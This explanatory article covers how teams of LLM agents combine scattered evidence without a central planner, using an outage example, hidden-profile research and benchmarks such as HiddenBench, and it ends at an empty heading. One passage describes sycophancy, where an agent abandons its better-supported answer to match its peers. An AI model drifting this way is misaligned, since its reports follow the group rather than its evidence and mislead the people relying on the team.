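# Aggregating partial observations across AI agents without a central planner

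## What a team with partial views is trying to work out

A group of AI agents can hold enough information to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. For example, one agent may have read the network logs and another the database's error messages, when finding the cause of a failure requires both. Information aggregation means combining scattered evidence to reach the answer it jointly supports. This is fairly simple when one program can collect all the evidence and reason over it, but harder when no program does that and the agents have to message one another and each reach a conclusion from what they receive.

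Most of these agents are programs built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude. *Sapien* (2026) describes the usual construction. The model has tools, which are functions that fetch information (reading an email, say) or change something in the world (making a bank transfer). A control program runs the model in a loop. At each step it gives the model the current context, which is the task and all tool calls so far with their results, and the model produces either the next tool call or a signal that the task is complete. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of such systems, the loop is what makes the system an agent. A single question put to a model doesn't qualify, and neither does a fixed script that doesn't adapt to new observations.

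An LLM agent knows only what its context contains about the case it is working on, and contexts differ between agents. Robots carry different sensors. Coding agents open different files because the whole codebase is too big for any one context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can take in at once. The evidence about outages in large computer systems is also widely scattered. *From Alert Floods to Precedence Forests* (2026) reviewed 100 severe incidents in company data centres. Logs alone were enough to find the cause in 56 of them, while others required detailed performance metrics, memory dumps or a reading of the source code. Problems often show up far from where they start. For example, one incident looked like a storage problem but came from a third party's network.

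Agents can't always overcome their partial views by sharing every observation with every other agent. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) identifies limits on bandwidth, memory and context length as obstacles, along with observations that one kind of agent makes and another can't interpret. Even an agent that receives all the evidence may fail to reason its way to the right answer. Agents therefore send summaries, which leave out some of what they observed.

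### Four agents and an outage

Suppose a website has gone down because of either a network fault or a database fault. Four agents investigate, initially treating the two causes as equally likely. They all see the same alert, and then each reads a log that the others cannot see.

An agent's belief means only the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states of the world, given what it has seen. This example needs just one of them, the probability that the network is at fault. The arithmetic is easier with odds, which are *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1.

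Suppose the alert goes off in 90% of network faults and 30% of database faults. It is three times as probable with a network fault as with a database fault, so its likelihood ratio is 3 to 1 for "network". Each log contains a warning that turns up in 60% of database faults and 30% of network faults, which gives a ratio of 2 to 1 for "database". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that only the ratio matters for comparing hypotheses. A rarer warning that turned up in 6% of database faults and 3% of network faults would therefore carry the same weight.

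Updating is then a multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Each agent starts at odds of 1 to 1, multiplies by 3 for the alert, halves the result for its log, and gets odds of 3 to 2 for "network", or 60%. All four get this figure without making a mistake.

When the evidence is combined, the alert counts only once because all four agents saw the same alert, while the four logs count separately. The odds for "network" are therefore 3 × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 3 to 16, so the probability of "database" is 16/19, or 84%. This is the full-information answer, the conclusion a competent reasoner would reach from all the agents' observations together.

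| Evidence in one place | Odds, network to database | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| The alert alone | 3 to 1 | 75% network |
| The alert and one log | 3 to 2 | 60% network |
| The alert and two logs | 3 to 4 | 57% database |
| The alert and three logs | 3 to 8 | 73% database |
| The alert and four logs | 3 to 16 | 84% database |

A single log is weaker than the alert and cannot overturn it. Two logs in the same hands can.

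The multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis and also independent given its negation. *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, by the statistician I. J. Good, credits both the rule and this condition to Alan Turing. The condition, called conditional independence, is weaker than plain independence, which the four logs don't have. Ignoring the alert, an agent that has read no logs should expect a warning in a given log with probability 45%. After finding one warning, it should raise that to 50% for the next log, because a database fault is now more likely. But an agent that already knew which fault had occurred would learn nothing about one log from reading another. In a database fault, for example, each log contains the warning 60% of the time, whatever the other logs contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry treats conditional independence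 as the usual case for distinct experiments. It is less safe to assume for AI agents, since two logs may copy their entries from the same monitoring program, in which case 16 to 3 overstates the case for "database".

### When local knowledge has survived

The full-information answer can be false. Of every 19 outages with exactly this evidence, 3 are network faults, and a team that answered "database" in those cases would be wrong despite reasoning well. In Shi and colleagues' formal model, chance also partly determines which action is correct, and the agents try to recover the probability that their combined observations support. That seems the right target for a team, since the four agents don't have the evidence to get beyond 84%, however well they communicate.

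Local knowledge is information that only one or a few agents on a team have. It survives when the team's answer moves toward what it supports. In the outage, all the private logs favour "database", so it survives here if the team's belief moves from 60% for "network" toward 84% for "database". A team that finishes at 60% for "network" has done no better than a single agent, but even a 50–50 finish means the team has made some use of the private logs.

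An observer can learn very little about this from agreement. Agents can agree on something false, and the four agents in the outage all agree before any of them has sent a message. This risk arises in practice. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the documentation for a product that runs teams of coding agents, suggests having five agents investigate rival explanations of a bug and try to disprove one another's. The sample instruction ends by asking them to record "whatever consensus emerges". The reasoning is that a theory that survives attack is more likely to be the real cause. This is sound to the extent that the attacks bring out private evidence. Giving the agents different starting theories also helps, because the four outage agents would otherwise all back "network" and have nothing to debate.

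### Doing without a central planner

Any one of the four could reach the full-information answer if the other three shared their logs with it. Many working systems pool information in a similar way. The fault-finding system in *Agentic Memory Enhanced Recursive Reasoning for Root Cause Localization in Microservices* (2026) has separate agents for logs, metrics and traces (records of which service called which). A fourth agent, the Consolidator, combines their findings into one account of each suspected cause but doesn't direct the other agents. In Anthropic's agent teams, teammates can message each other directly, but a lead agent assigns tasks and synthesizes the results. This makes the lead a central planner, meaning one agent or program that receives all the reports and tells the others what to do.

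Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, call a team decentralized when every agent can message every other and the group decides by consensus, with nobody in charge. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) models such a team as a Dec-POMDP, the standard model of agents who share a goal but act on separate observations. In this model, each agent has only its own observations and history, its tools, and the messages it has received. A team can use a rule for combining information without having a central planner, provided that every agent can apply the rule itself. For example, the four outage agents could each average the numbers they hear, although averaging is a poor rule here.

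The best-known argument against relying on a centre comes from economics. In the 1930s and early 1940s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could direct a whole economy efficiently. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that no board has that information. It exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people. Much of it concerns the circumstances of a particular time and place. For example, a shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a manager knows of a machine standing idle. Sending statistics to the centre doesn't solve the problem, because statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot has to make the decision.

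Hayek saw that leaving decisions to the person on the spot was only part of an answer, since that person knows too little about conditions elsewhere. His solution was the price system. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economize on it without being told to. Most of them never learn whether a mine has closed or a new use for tin has appeared. They don't need to, because the price is a very short message that contains just the information they need.

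The parallel with a team of AI agents is only partial. Users of tin can ignore the cause of a shortage, but agents diagnosing an outage need to find the cause, and no market price sums up their logs for them. The logs are also already text that a program can copy, unlike a shopkeeper's feel for the neighbourhood. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, make this kind of objection to Hayek in general. They argue that AI can turn unwritten local knowledge into data and also increases the amount of data a centre can process, making central control more feasible than it was in 1945.

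For AI teams, then, the case for decentralization is probably mainly that a central agent can process only so much information, rather than that some knowledge can't be transmitted. Tracing a serious outage, for example, can mean working through several days of logs from several subsystems. Experiments so far don't show that either centralized or decentralized teams are better at every task. Kim and colleagues compared team structures on six sets of tasks, with equal computing budgets. In financial analysis, teams with a central orchestrator raised the success rate by 80.8% relative to a single agent, and decentralized teams raised it by 74.5%. In web research, decentralized teams gained 9.2% and orchestrated teams gained almost nothing. In a planning game where steps have to follow in strict order, both did far worse than a single agent. The study used 2025 models, and a single agent could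 have looked up everything it needed in any of these tasks, so the results are better evidence about the overhead of organizing a team than about pooling knowledge that its members hold separately.

Engineers face a version of the same problem when they combine readings from a network of noisy sensors that each cover only part of the scene. Psychologists study another version in groups of people who discuss the facts everyone has and miss those that only one member could have supplied. Stasser and Titus studied this in a 1985 paper.

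### How the knowledge gets lost

The team can lose knowledge between the four private logs and the 84% answer because nobody reports it, because the team combines the reports badly, or because an agent with the better answer gives it up under pressure.

Agents can fail to report a fact without meaning to hide it. Suppose the outage agents only name their suspects, and vote four to nil for "network" without ever discussing the logs. An agent that does not realize the others lack its log has no particular reason to mention it. This appears to be common. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) found that teams averaged 30.1% accuracy when the decisive facts were split among their members, against 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. They trace the gap mainly to members not sharing what they knew.

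A team can also fail by combining reports badly, even when they contain everything it needs. If each outage agent reports a 60% belief in "network" and the team averages these numbers, the result is still 60%, and the team has learned nothing. But the alert alone would justify 75%, so a listener who knows that everyone saw the same alert can work out that each agent's logs must have favoured "database" by 2 to 1. Even a single agent can weigh its evidence badly. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a test of agents that diagnose faults in cloud systems, found agents that retrieved useful evidence but gave it too little weight, in some cases blaming network delay for a defect in the code.

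Pressure from the group does harm after an agent has made progress. Suppose one of the four agents receives a colleague's log in a private message. With the alert and two logs, it moves to 57% for "database" and tells the group. The other agents still answer "network". Their answers rest on the alert, which it has already counted, and on logs that favour "database", so they give it no good reason to change its mind. It may change its answer anyway. Shi and colleagues describe this as sycophancy, where an agent's report drifts toward the previous speaker's regardless of its own evidence. If the agent gives way before passing on the two logs, the group is again unanimous for "network", even though one member has seen enough evidence to doubt it.

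## Getting each agent to report what only it knows

The four outage agents face what psychologists call a hidden profile, a task in which the facts everyone has favour a wrong option and the facts that members hold separately reveal the right one. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two candidates. Candidate A has six good points and three bad ones, and Candidate B has three good and six bad. All three judges know A's bad points and B's good ones. Each judge also knows two of A's good points and two of B's bad points that the other judges don't. Every judge therefore sees two good points and three bad ones for A, and three good and two bad for B, so all three would vote for B, the worse candidate. They can discover that A is better only by exchanging the facts they hold.

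### Why discussion favours what everyone knows

In the original experiment, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight positive attributes, the other two had four each, and all three had four negative attributes. A was the best candidate only in the sense that the total information favoured A, which is the same standard as the full-information answer.

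Some groups received the complete profiles. In the rest, each student read two of Candidate A's eight good points and all four of A's bad ones, but every group still had the whole profile among its members and could have rebuilt it by talking. Of the 18 groups with complete profiles, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. In the version designed to make everyone favour Candidate B, support for B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after it, so talking made things slightly worse. The experimenters had warned all the students that their colleagues might know things they didn't.

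Stasser and Titus explain the result with a biased sampling model. People mention only some of what they know, and a fact that more people know has more chances to come up. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to all four goes unmentioned only if all four leave it out, so it comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A fact known to only one member comes up 30% of the time. The model also assumes a second bias, that people tend to mention facts supporting the option they already prefer. In a hidden profile, both biases favor the common facts, because those facts created the wrong preference.

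The students' memories fit this account. After discussion, members of the groups with divided information recalled more good points about the winning candidate, most of which everyone in the group had known beforehand. They recalled no more of the winner's bad points, although these were the points they could have learned from their colleagues.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a meta-analysis. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had all the facts, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!*, report that decision quality in the meta-analysis correlated at r = 0.56 with coverage, the extent to which a group brought out its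 members' unique facts. It correlated at only r = 0.25 with focus, the extent to which the discussion concentrated on those facts. Coverage therefore accounts for about 31% of the variation in decision quality, and focus for about 6%. This suggests that a team should worry more about whether each private fact gets mentioned than about how long it spends on common ones. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, similarly found that when groups chose the winner of a teaching award, only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of the decision.

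Better incentives don't seem to solve the problem. When Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid people for choosing the best candidate, groups still chose that candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

Getting the facts mentioned may not be enough for people either. In an experiment in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, participants read the record of a discussion that included every fact, and still hardly ever found the right answer. People discount evidence against the option they first preferred. Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that this alone would keep almost half of all groups from the right answer, even after they had shared every fact. They also describe an experiment in which groups that exchanged facts before stating their preferences solved 40% of hidden profiles, compared with 7% for groups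 that started with preferences.

Human groups therefore fail both because members don't mention some facts and because they underrate the facts they do hear. The remedy for a team of AI agents depends on which of these mistakes the agents make.

### HiddenBench

Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for LLM agents. In one task, four village leaders must choose an evacuation route. They can take a bridge to West City, a tunnel to East Town, or a driveway or walking trail up North Hill. All four know that the two towns are ready to receive them and that a mudslide blocks the hill's walking trails. Each leader also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading to the tunnel, and a massive fire is blocking the truck. The first two facts together rule out the bridge,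 and the last two together rule out the tunnel, which leaves the driveway.

Li and colleagues wrote three tasks by hand, adapted five from published experiments on people, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generate 200 candidates for the rest. GPT-4.1 agents then tried each candidate without talking to each other, in ten sessions with all the facts and ten with the facts divided among them. Fifty-seven candidates passed, meaning the agents were right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share. This check makes it less likely that a team failed because the task was too hard or succeeded because one member could have solved it alone.

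The task generator's instructions also required that removing any one private fact should leave the right answer uncertain, so a team may get little credit for sharing most of what it knows. If each of four private facts had an independent 70% chance of coming up, all four would come up in only 24% of discussions. The outage requires less sharing, since an agent that has two of the logs will already lean toward "database".

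Accuracy in HiddenBench is the share of agents that end up with the right answer. The averages already given, 30.1% for teams and 80.7% for single agents with all the facts, cover 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Results varied widely between models. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, at 67.1% in teams and 98.1% with full information, while GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. A model's accuracy with full information was a poor predictor of its accuracy in a team. The GPT-5 variants, for example, reasoned better with full information than the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini but did not substantially beat it in teams.

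Li and colleagues also gave the three handwritten tasks to 96 people in groups of four, who chatted for 15 minutes and earned money for right answers.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed 54% of the gap for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. The agents were better than people at solving the puzzle when they had all the information, but worse at collecting that information through discussion.

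Some of the difficulty may come from the instructions. HiddenBench agents receive one shuffled list of facts that doesn't show which ones their colleagues lack, whereas the students in 1985 were at least warned that they might not all have the same facts. The agents must also keep each message to one or two sentences. Still, real agents often don't know what their colleagues have read, so an engineer could easily build a team with the same problem.

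### More rounds, firmer instructions and larger teams

Li and colleagues tried two obvious fixes with GPT-4.1 on the three handwritten tasks, letting the agents talk for longer and telling them to share information.

| Condition | Agents correct |
|---|---|
| 5 rounds of discussion | 10.8% |
| 10 rounds | 20.0% |
| 15 rounds | 23.3% |
| 20 rounds | 13.3% |
| Instructed to be cooperative | 20.0% |
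| Instructed to reason step by step | 22.2% |
| Informed that members have different facts | 36.7% |
| Instructed to share all information | 46.7% |
| Single agent with all the facts | 73.3% |

Li and colleagues suggest that the drop at 20 rounds happens because long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus. That is plausible, but with only three tasks, the margins of error are wide enough that the drop could be chance. It is safer to conclude that extra rounds did not come close to solving the problem.

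Only the instructions about information helped. Being agreeable and reasoning carefully about facts an agent already has don't bring out unshared facts. Even when told to share everything, the team did much worse than one fully informed agent could. Agents had to carry out that instruction themselves, a sentence or two at a time.

Larger teams did worse overall. Discussion raised accuracy by 34.8 percentage points in teams of three, 25.0 in teams of four and only 0.6 in teams of seven. The decline was uneven, since teams of six beat teams of five, and Li and colleagues had just five tasks for each size above four. But a decline would be expected on strict tasks, because adding agents brings in more evidence but also more necessary facts that may go unreported. If each fact independently has a 70% chance of coming up, the chance that all of them do falls from 34% with three private facts to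 8% with seven.

### Appointed dissenters

Another common suggestion is to assign someone to disagree. Evidence from human groups supports real disagreement more than assigned disagreement. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, studied 135 groups of three and found that dissent before the discussion improved decisions. Stasser and Titus had expected the same, but found that groups split between the two weaker candidates were no more likely to discover the best one than groups united behind one of them.

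Assigned dissent has a mixed record. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues had each member of a three-person group argue for a different candidate. The groups discussed more unshared facts, but Nicholson and colleagues note that the groups' decisions were no better. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found that appointing a devil's advocate did improve decisions but also increased personal friction. They warned that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger. Friction may matter less to AI agents, but that warning applies to them too.

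In HiddenBench, the effect of dissent depended on the model. Li and colleagues instructed between zero and four of the four agents to take an adversarial stance. One dissenter roughly doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy, from 23.3% to 49.2%, but further dissenters removed most of that gain. GPT-5-Mini teams scored zero without a dissenter and 36.1% with two or three. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, a single dissenter cut accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%, apparently by disrupting a team that was already sharing information well. Adding a dissenter without first measuring the team's performance could therefore make it worse.

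A dissenter can argue against the leading answer without sharing any new facts, and a team can stop agreeing on that answer and still not settle on the right one. When Li and colleagues told the whole GPT-4.1 team to be "very conflictual", 25.8% of agents chose the right answer, but no team had a majority for it.

### Where the failure occurs

Li and colleagues then ran two tests to distinguish failures to share facts from failures to use them. In Reveal-All, a program attaches everything an agent knows to its first message, so no agent has to decide what to mention. In Secretary, an extra agent summarizes the facts shared in each round. The summary helps the other agents keep track of those facts but cannot include any that nobody mentioned.

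| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Reveal-All | 92.6% | 98.2% |

It is fairly clear that the GPT-4.1 agents could use the facts when they had them, and that a good summary helped little because the agents had mostly not shared them. In the human experiments, by contrast, people often clung to their first preference after reading a full exchange. The Gemini-2.5-Flash results point to a different problem. Adding a secretary raised a team from 17.3% to 71.3%, so many of the facts must have reached the discussion and then been overlooked, unless the summaries also prompted agents to share more. Another benchmark, Silo-Bench, finds the failure at a different stage.

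These scores come from 18 tasks, the three handwritten ones and 15 drawn at random. The starting scores look oddly low, since GPT-4.1 scored 32.1% across all 58 of the benchmark's four-agent tasks and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0% on the whole benchmark. Randomly drawn tasks would rarely be so much harder by chance, so the setup may have differed in some way. The sizes of the gains are therefore less trustworthy than the teams' final scores. Even measured from 32.1%, a rise to 92.6% is very large.

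The transcripts fit the diagnosis. Agents in the better teams said when a fact was new to them ("Your point about the dam is new to me") and asked for missing facts, while those in the weaker teams agreed on East Town before anyone had mentioned the decisive facts.

### Exchange, then decide

A team usually can't rely on a program that pastes every agent's knowledge into its first message. Li and colleagues therefore tested a lighter procedure, which any team could follow without a planner:

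1. In the first exchange round, each agent gives one or two facts relevant to the decision, and one reason why the current front-runner may be wrong.
2. The agents do this a second time, having read the first round.
3. Each agent then summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes.

The procedure does not tell agents that their information differs or which facts are private. On the same 18 tasks, with five runs each, it raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 80.0%, Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 72.7%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's from 4.3% to 74.3%.

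Reporting so few facts is enough only if agents choose them well. In the evacuation task, each agent has seven common facts and one private one, and over two rounds it reports between two and four of the eight. If agents chose at random, each would report its private fact at most half the time, and all four would report theirs in at most 6% of discussions. They must have chosen much better than that. One likely reason is that agents can read what others have said and avoid repeating it. Asking them for a reason against the front-runner probably also helps, because the private facts in a hidden profile mostly count against it. Li and colleagues did not test the parts of the procedure separately, so these explanations are only guesses. If the second is right, the procedure should work less well when the private evidence supports the front-runner, although the team needs it less then.

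In the outage, "network" is the leading answer. When each agent is asked for a reason to doubt it, the obvious one to give is the warning in its own log. Once all four warnings are shared, every agent can work out the full-information answer for itself.

### When to keep asking

A fixed two rounds will be too many for some questions and too few for others. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur et al., August 2026) describes a system that monitors the discussion and decides after each message whether to ask for more and whom to ask.

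After every message, each agent reports a probability for each possible answer, and the system averages these. It then computes six numbers: how uncertain the average is, how far the agents disagree, how repetitive the last message was, how much new evidence it contained, how long the transcript has become, and whether the group is agreeing too early. The system penalizes the group for early agreement when the average belief in the leading answer exceeds 70%, the last message scored below 0.30 for new evidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and the discussion is still in its early rounds. It therefore does not apply this penalty to a group that is confident just after hearing a decisive new fact.

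The simplest controller uses fixed thresholds on these numbers. It prompts an agent to challenge the leading answer when confidence is high and recent evidence is weak, to clarify when agents disagree, and to offer a new fact when messages have become repetitive. Otherwise it requests evidence. Challenges and clarifications go to the agent whose beliefs differ most from the average, while requests for evidence go to the agent that has spoken least, because it is most likely to have something it hasn't shared. The controller allows a vote only after a minimum number of rounds, when the leading answer is well ahead, disagreement is low and the warning about early agreement is off.

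Before acting, the system tries each possible request in a trial copy of the discussion and scores the results. If the controller's choice scores much worse than the best alternative, the system replaces it. The cutoff for "much worse" comes from conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses past runs to set a limit a new case will meet with a chosen probability. This guarantee applies only to the next request, as judged by the system's own score, and doesn't ensure that the team's final answer is right.

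Across 12 models on HiddenBench tasks, the threshold rules averaged 83% accuracy, against 26% for agents speaking in turn. Accuracy under the rules was also 13 percentage points higher than for agents that had all the facts but no discussion. Those agents sometimes overlooked evidence or committed too soon, so their accuracy was not an upper limit. The gain was much smaller on a second set of tasks, about planning group travel, where the best controller reached 66.8% and speaking in turn reached 49.8%.

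The comparison on HiddenBench probably makes the controller look better than it is. Babu and colleagues' prompts put an agent's private facts under a heading saying that only that agent can see them, while HiddenBench's prompts do not. In Li and colleagues' test, telling agents that members have different facts raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 36.7%. Labeling the exact facts could help more, and Babu and colleagues do not report how the controller performs without the label.

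Accuracy also depends on what the controller asks for. When Babu and colleagues stopped the controller from asking a quiet agent for evidence, accuracy fell by an average of 4.6 points. It fell by 3.8 points without the request for a new fact, and by only 1.2 without the challenge to the leading answer. This gives some support for asking quiet members to contribute before assigning an agent to argue against the leading answer.

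Stopping the discussion early can hurt results. In a test with the model Qwen3-8B, the system chose at random among the requests that had passed its check. A controller that kept the discussion going for an average of 9.5 rounds scored 82.75%. One that could call a vote stopped after an average of 5.4 rounds and scored 63%, and the threshold rules stopped after 3.2 and scored 64.5%. With the same model, the threshold rules scored 91.1% when they were also used to choose the requests. The harm from stopping early therefore seems to depend on how good the earlier questions were.

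The controller is close to a central planner. It reads every agent's beliefs and tells the agents when to speak and what about, although it never sees the private facts and doesn't choose the answer. A team could probably do without it. The threshold rules averaged about 82% across the 12 models without the trial discussions, so the most centralized and computationally demanding step added almost nothing to accuracy. If agents posted their beliefs publicly, each could apply the same thresholds and work out whose turn it was. They would still need a shared way to score how much new evidence a message contains, and Babu and colleagues did not test such a version.

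Accuracy can also depend on which model reads which evidence. Babu and colleagues put four different models in a team and rotated them through the four positions, so that each model received different private facts each time. The threshold rules' accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 96.6%, although the models and the facts were the same throughout. A fact is less likely to influence the team's answer if the agent that holds it explains it badly.

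Most of HiddenBench's models date from 2025, so its 30.1% average is a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026, which neither paper tests. The newest model in Babu and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got 95.4% of the tasks right when given all the facts, 43.1% when its agents spoke in turn, and 100% with the threshold rules. This suggests that better reasoning had not removed the problem by mid-2026, and that a strong model can do much better when asked the right questions.

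### What full disclosure costs

Given how well Reveal-All worked, the simplest policy would be for every agent to send everything it has. This takes few tokens in HiddenBench because each agent knows only a handful of sentences, but most of what each agent receives is redundant. In the evacuation task, each agent would receive 24 facts from the other three agents, of which only 3 are new to it. When the private evidence is several days of system logs, full disclosure runs into the same context limits that led to dividing the work.

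More facts also don't help an agent that can't combine them. In the travel tasks, an agent has to add up several people's likes and dislikes for each of four plans. Agents that had all the information but no discussion were right 36.6% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Teams that had to talk did better.

Privacy is another problem, one that puzzles about villages and bridges leave out. An agent that handles medical records or customers' messages may have no right to copy them to other agents, especially those run by another company. Exchange-then-decide reduces this problem, since an agent can report that its log contains the warning without sending the log. But the agent then has to choose what to report, and it can choose badly.

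That choice is hard because a fact's importance can depend on something another agent knows. Li and colleagues raise this as an objection to treating forced disclosure as a general solution, since nobody in a real task has listed the relevant facts beforehand. In the evacuation task, for example, the agent that knows the river is just below the bridge might reasonably count this in the bridge's favor, or think it not worth mentioning. It becomes a reason to avoid the bridge when another agent mentions the dam. A second round of exchange gives the first agent a chance to realize this and report the fact.

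## Choosing what agents send and how often

An agent that can't send everything it has seen has four main options for sending less. They are shown here for an outage agent that has seen the alert and found a warning in its log.

| Message | Example | Cost | What the receiver can't recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observation | The log itself | Up to several days of text | Nothing |
| Bare conclusion | "Network" | One word | The evidence and its strength |
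| Probability | "60% network" | One number | The evidence and how much there was |
| Belief distribution | "60% network, 30% database, 10% power" | One number per possibility | The evidence and how much there was |

"Network" is the shortest message and the least useful. The agent that finds the warning is 60% sure of a network fault, and it would have been 84% sure if its log had contained no warning. It sends "network" in both cases, so the other agents learn nothing about its log.

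If an agent reports "60%", a colleague who knows that everyone saw the same alert can work out that the agent's log favored "database" 2 to 1. With three such numbers and its own log, each agent can reach the same answer as if it had read every log. But agents can't tell from the numbers whether two logs copied the same monitoring program. If they did, a colleague who multiplied both ratios would be double counting, or treating reports based on the same evidence as independent.

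A probability also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) uses the example of a coin that could have any bias, with every bias equally likely. An agent that has seen one head puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and so does an agent that has seen three heads and a tail. If a colleague has seen a single tail and reports 1/3, the reports are the same in both cases, but the pooled tosses give 1/2 in the first and 4/7 in the second.

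With only two suspects, the probability of one determines the probability of the other, so a full distribution adds nothing. With more suspects, the full distribution shows what the agent would believe if its leading answer turned out to be wrong. But it requires a number for every possibility, so an agent searching 2,500 places might in practice send only the few highest probabilities.

### Exchanging beliefs until they match

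Agents can communicate through probabilities alone by taking turns to state them and updating on what they hear. Aumann's main theorem describes the end point of this process for two people who start with the same probabilities and then see different things. If their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge requires that both people know the numbers, that each knows the other knows them, that each knows *that*, and so on indefinitely. Two people who trust each other can create common knowledge by telling each other their numbers.

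The proof starts from the set of all situations compatible with what is common knowledge. If it is common knowledge that the first person's probability is 70%, then it is 70% whatever she may have observed within that set. Averaging over all those possible observations gives 70%, so that is the event's probability across the whole set. The same argument applies to the second person's probability over the same set, so it must also be 70%.

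Two agents can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In an example adapted from Aumann, a fault is equally likely to be in any of four servers, and the agents want to know whether the faulty server is one of the old ones, 1 and 4. The fault is in server 1. Agent A can tell only whether the fault is in the first two servers or the last two, so its probability for "old" is 1/2. Agent B can tell only whether the fault is in server 4, so its probability is 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability without asking, but Aumann's theorem doesn't apply because B can't be sure that A knows B's probability. As far as B knows, the fault could be in server 3, in which case A couldn't rule out server 4 and wouldn't know whether B's probability was 1/3 or 1.

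The agents resolve this by taking turns stating their estimates. A says 1/2, but B learns nothing because A would say that in any case. B says 1/3, so A learns that B has ruled out server 4. A says 1/2 again, and this time B learns something, because if the fault were in server 3, A would now know it and say 0. B therefore rules out server 3 and moves to 1/2, which is also the full-information answer.

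Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that if each agent has a finite number of possible observations, the two reach the same probability after finitely many exchanges. Each agent updates by inferring what the other must have seen to report its probability, rather than by compromising.

Agents can also learn from each other when they already agree. A blog post reviewing *We Can't Disagree Forever* describes a coin that lands on its favoured side 90% of the time, with heads and tails equally likely to be that side. The coin is flipped twice, and two agents each see one of the flips at random, possibly the same one. Both see heads, so each is 90% sure that the coin favours heads. When the first agent states this confidence, the second becomes 94% sure. If they could also say which flip they saw, they would end at 90% if it was the same flip and 99% if it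 wasn't.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that agents exchanging probabilities can repeat the same conflicting numbers for any number of steps and then suddenly agree. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they construct a conversation in which the agents say 1/4 four times in a row and then both say 3/4. Each repetition rules out some observation that would have made the speaker certain. They also prove that any finite series of stated probabilities could be the start of a perfectly rational conversation, unless an agent claims certainty and the next speaker doesn't immediately agree. An engineer therefore can't tell from a transcript of probabilities alone whether the agents are reasoning well, and repetition doesn't prove that they have nothing left to learn.

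### Two coins

Agents can agree on a probability without it being the right one. Suppose two agents each see a different fair coin and must say whether the coins match. Whether an agent sees heads or tails, it gives a 50% chance of a match. The agents therefore agree at once, as both knew they would, and exchanging probabilities again changes nothing. If each agent instead said "heads" or "tails", both would know the answer for certain.

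The 50% fails for the same reason that "network" failed as a message. The agent would have sent it whatever it had seen.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis describe such cases as rare. They say that, with probability 1, their process takes the agents to the pooled answer in one step. The blog post uses dice to show why. If two agents each roll a fair die and ask whether the results match, both say 1/6 and learn nothing. But suppose the dice are slightly unfair, with a different chance for each face, all between 16.4% and 17.0%. An agent that rolled a six then says 17.0%, and the other agent can infer the roll from that number. Almost any departure from perfect symmetry has this effect.

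This is less reassuring for AI agents than it sounds, because it requires the speaker to report an exact probability and the listener to know which observation would produce it. An agent that rounds to the nearest 5% would say 15% for all six faces. Symmetry can also arise naturally. If one agent knows which of two equally common versions of a program the client runs, and another knows which version the server runs, asking whether the versions match is the two-coin problem again.

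### When agreement does imply accuracy

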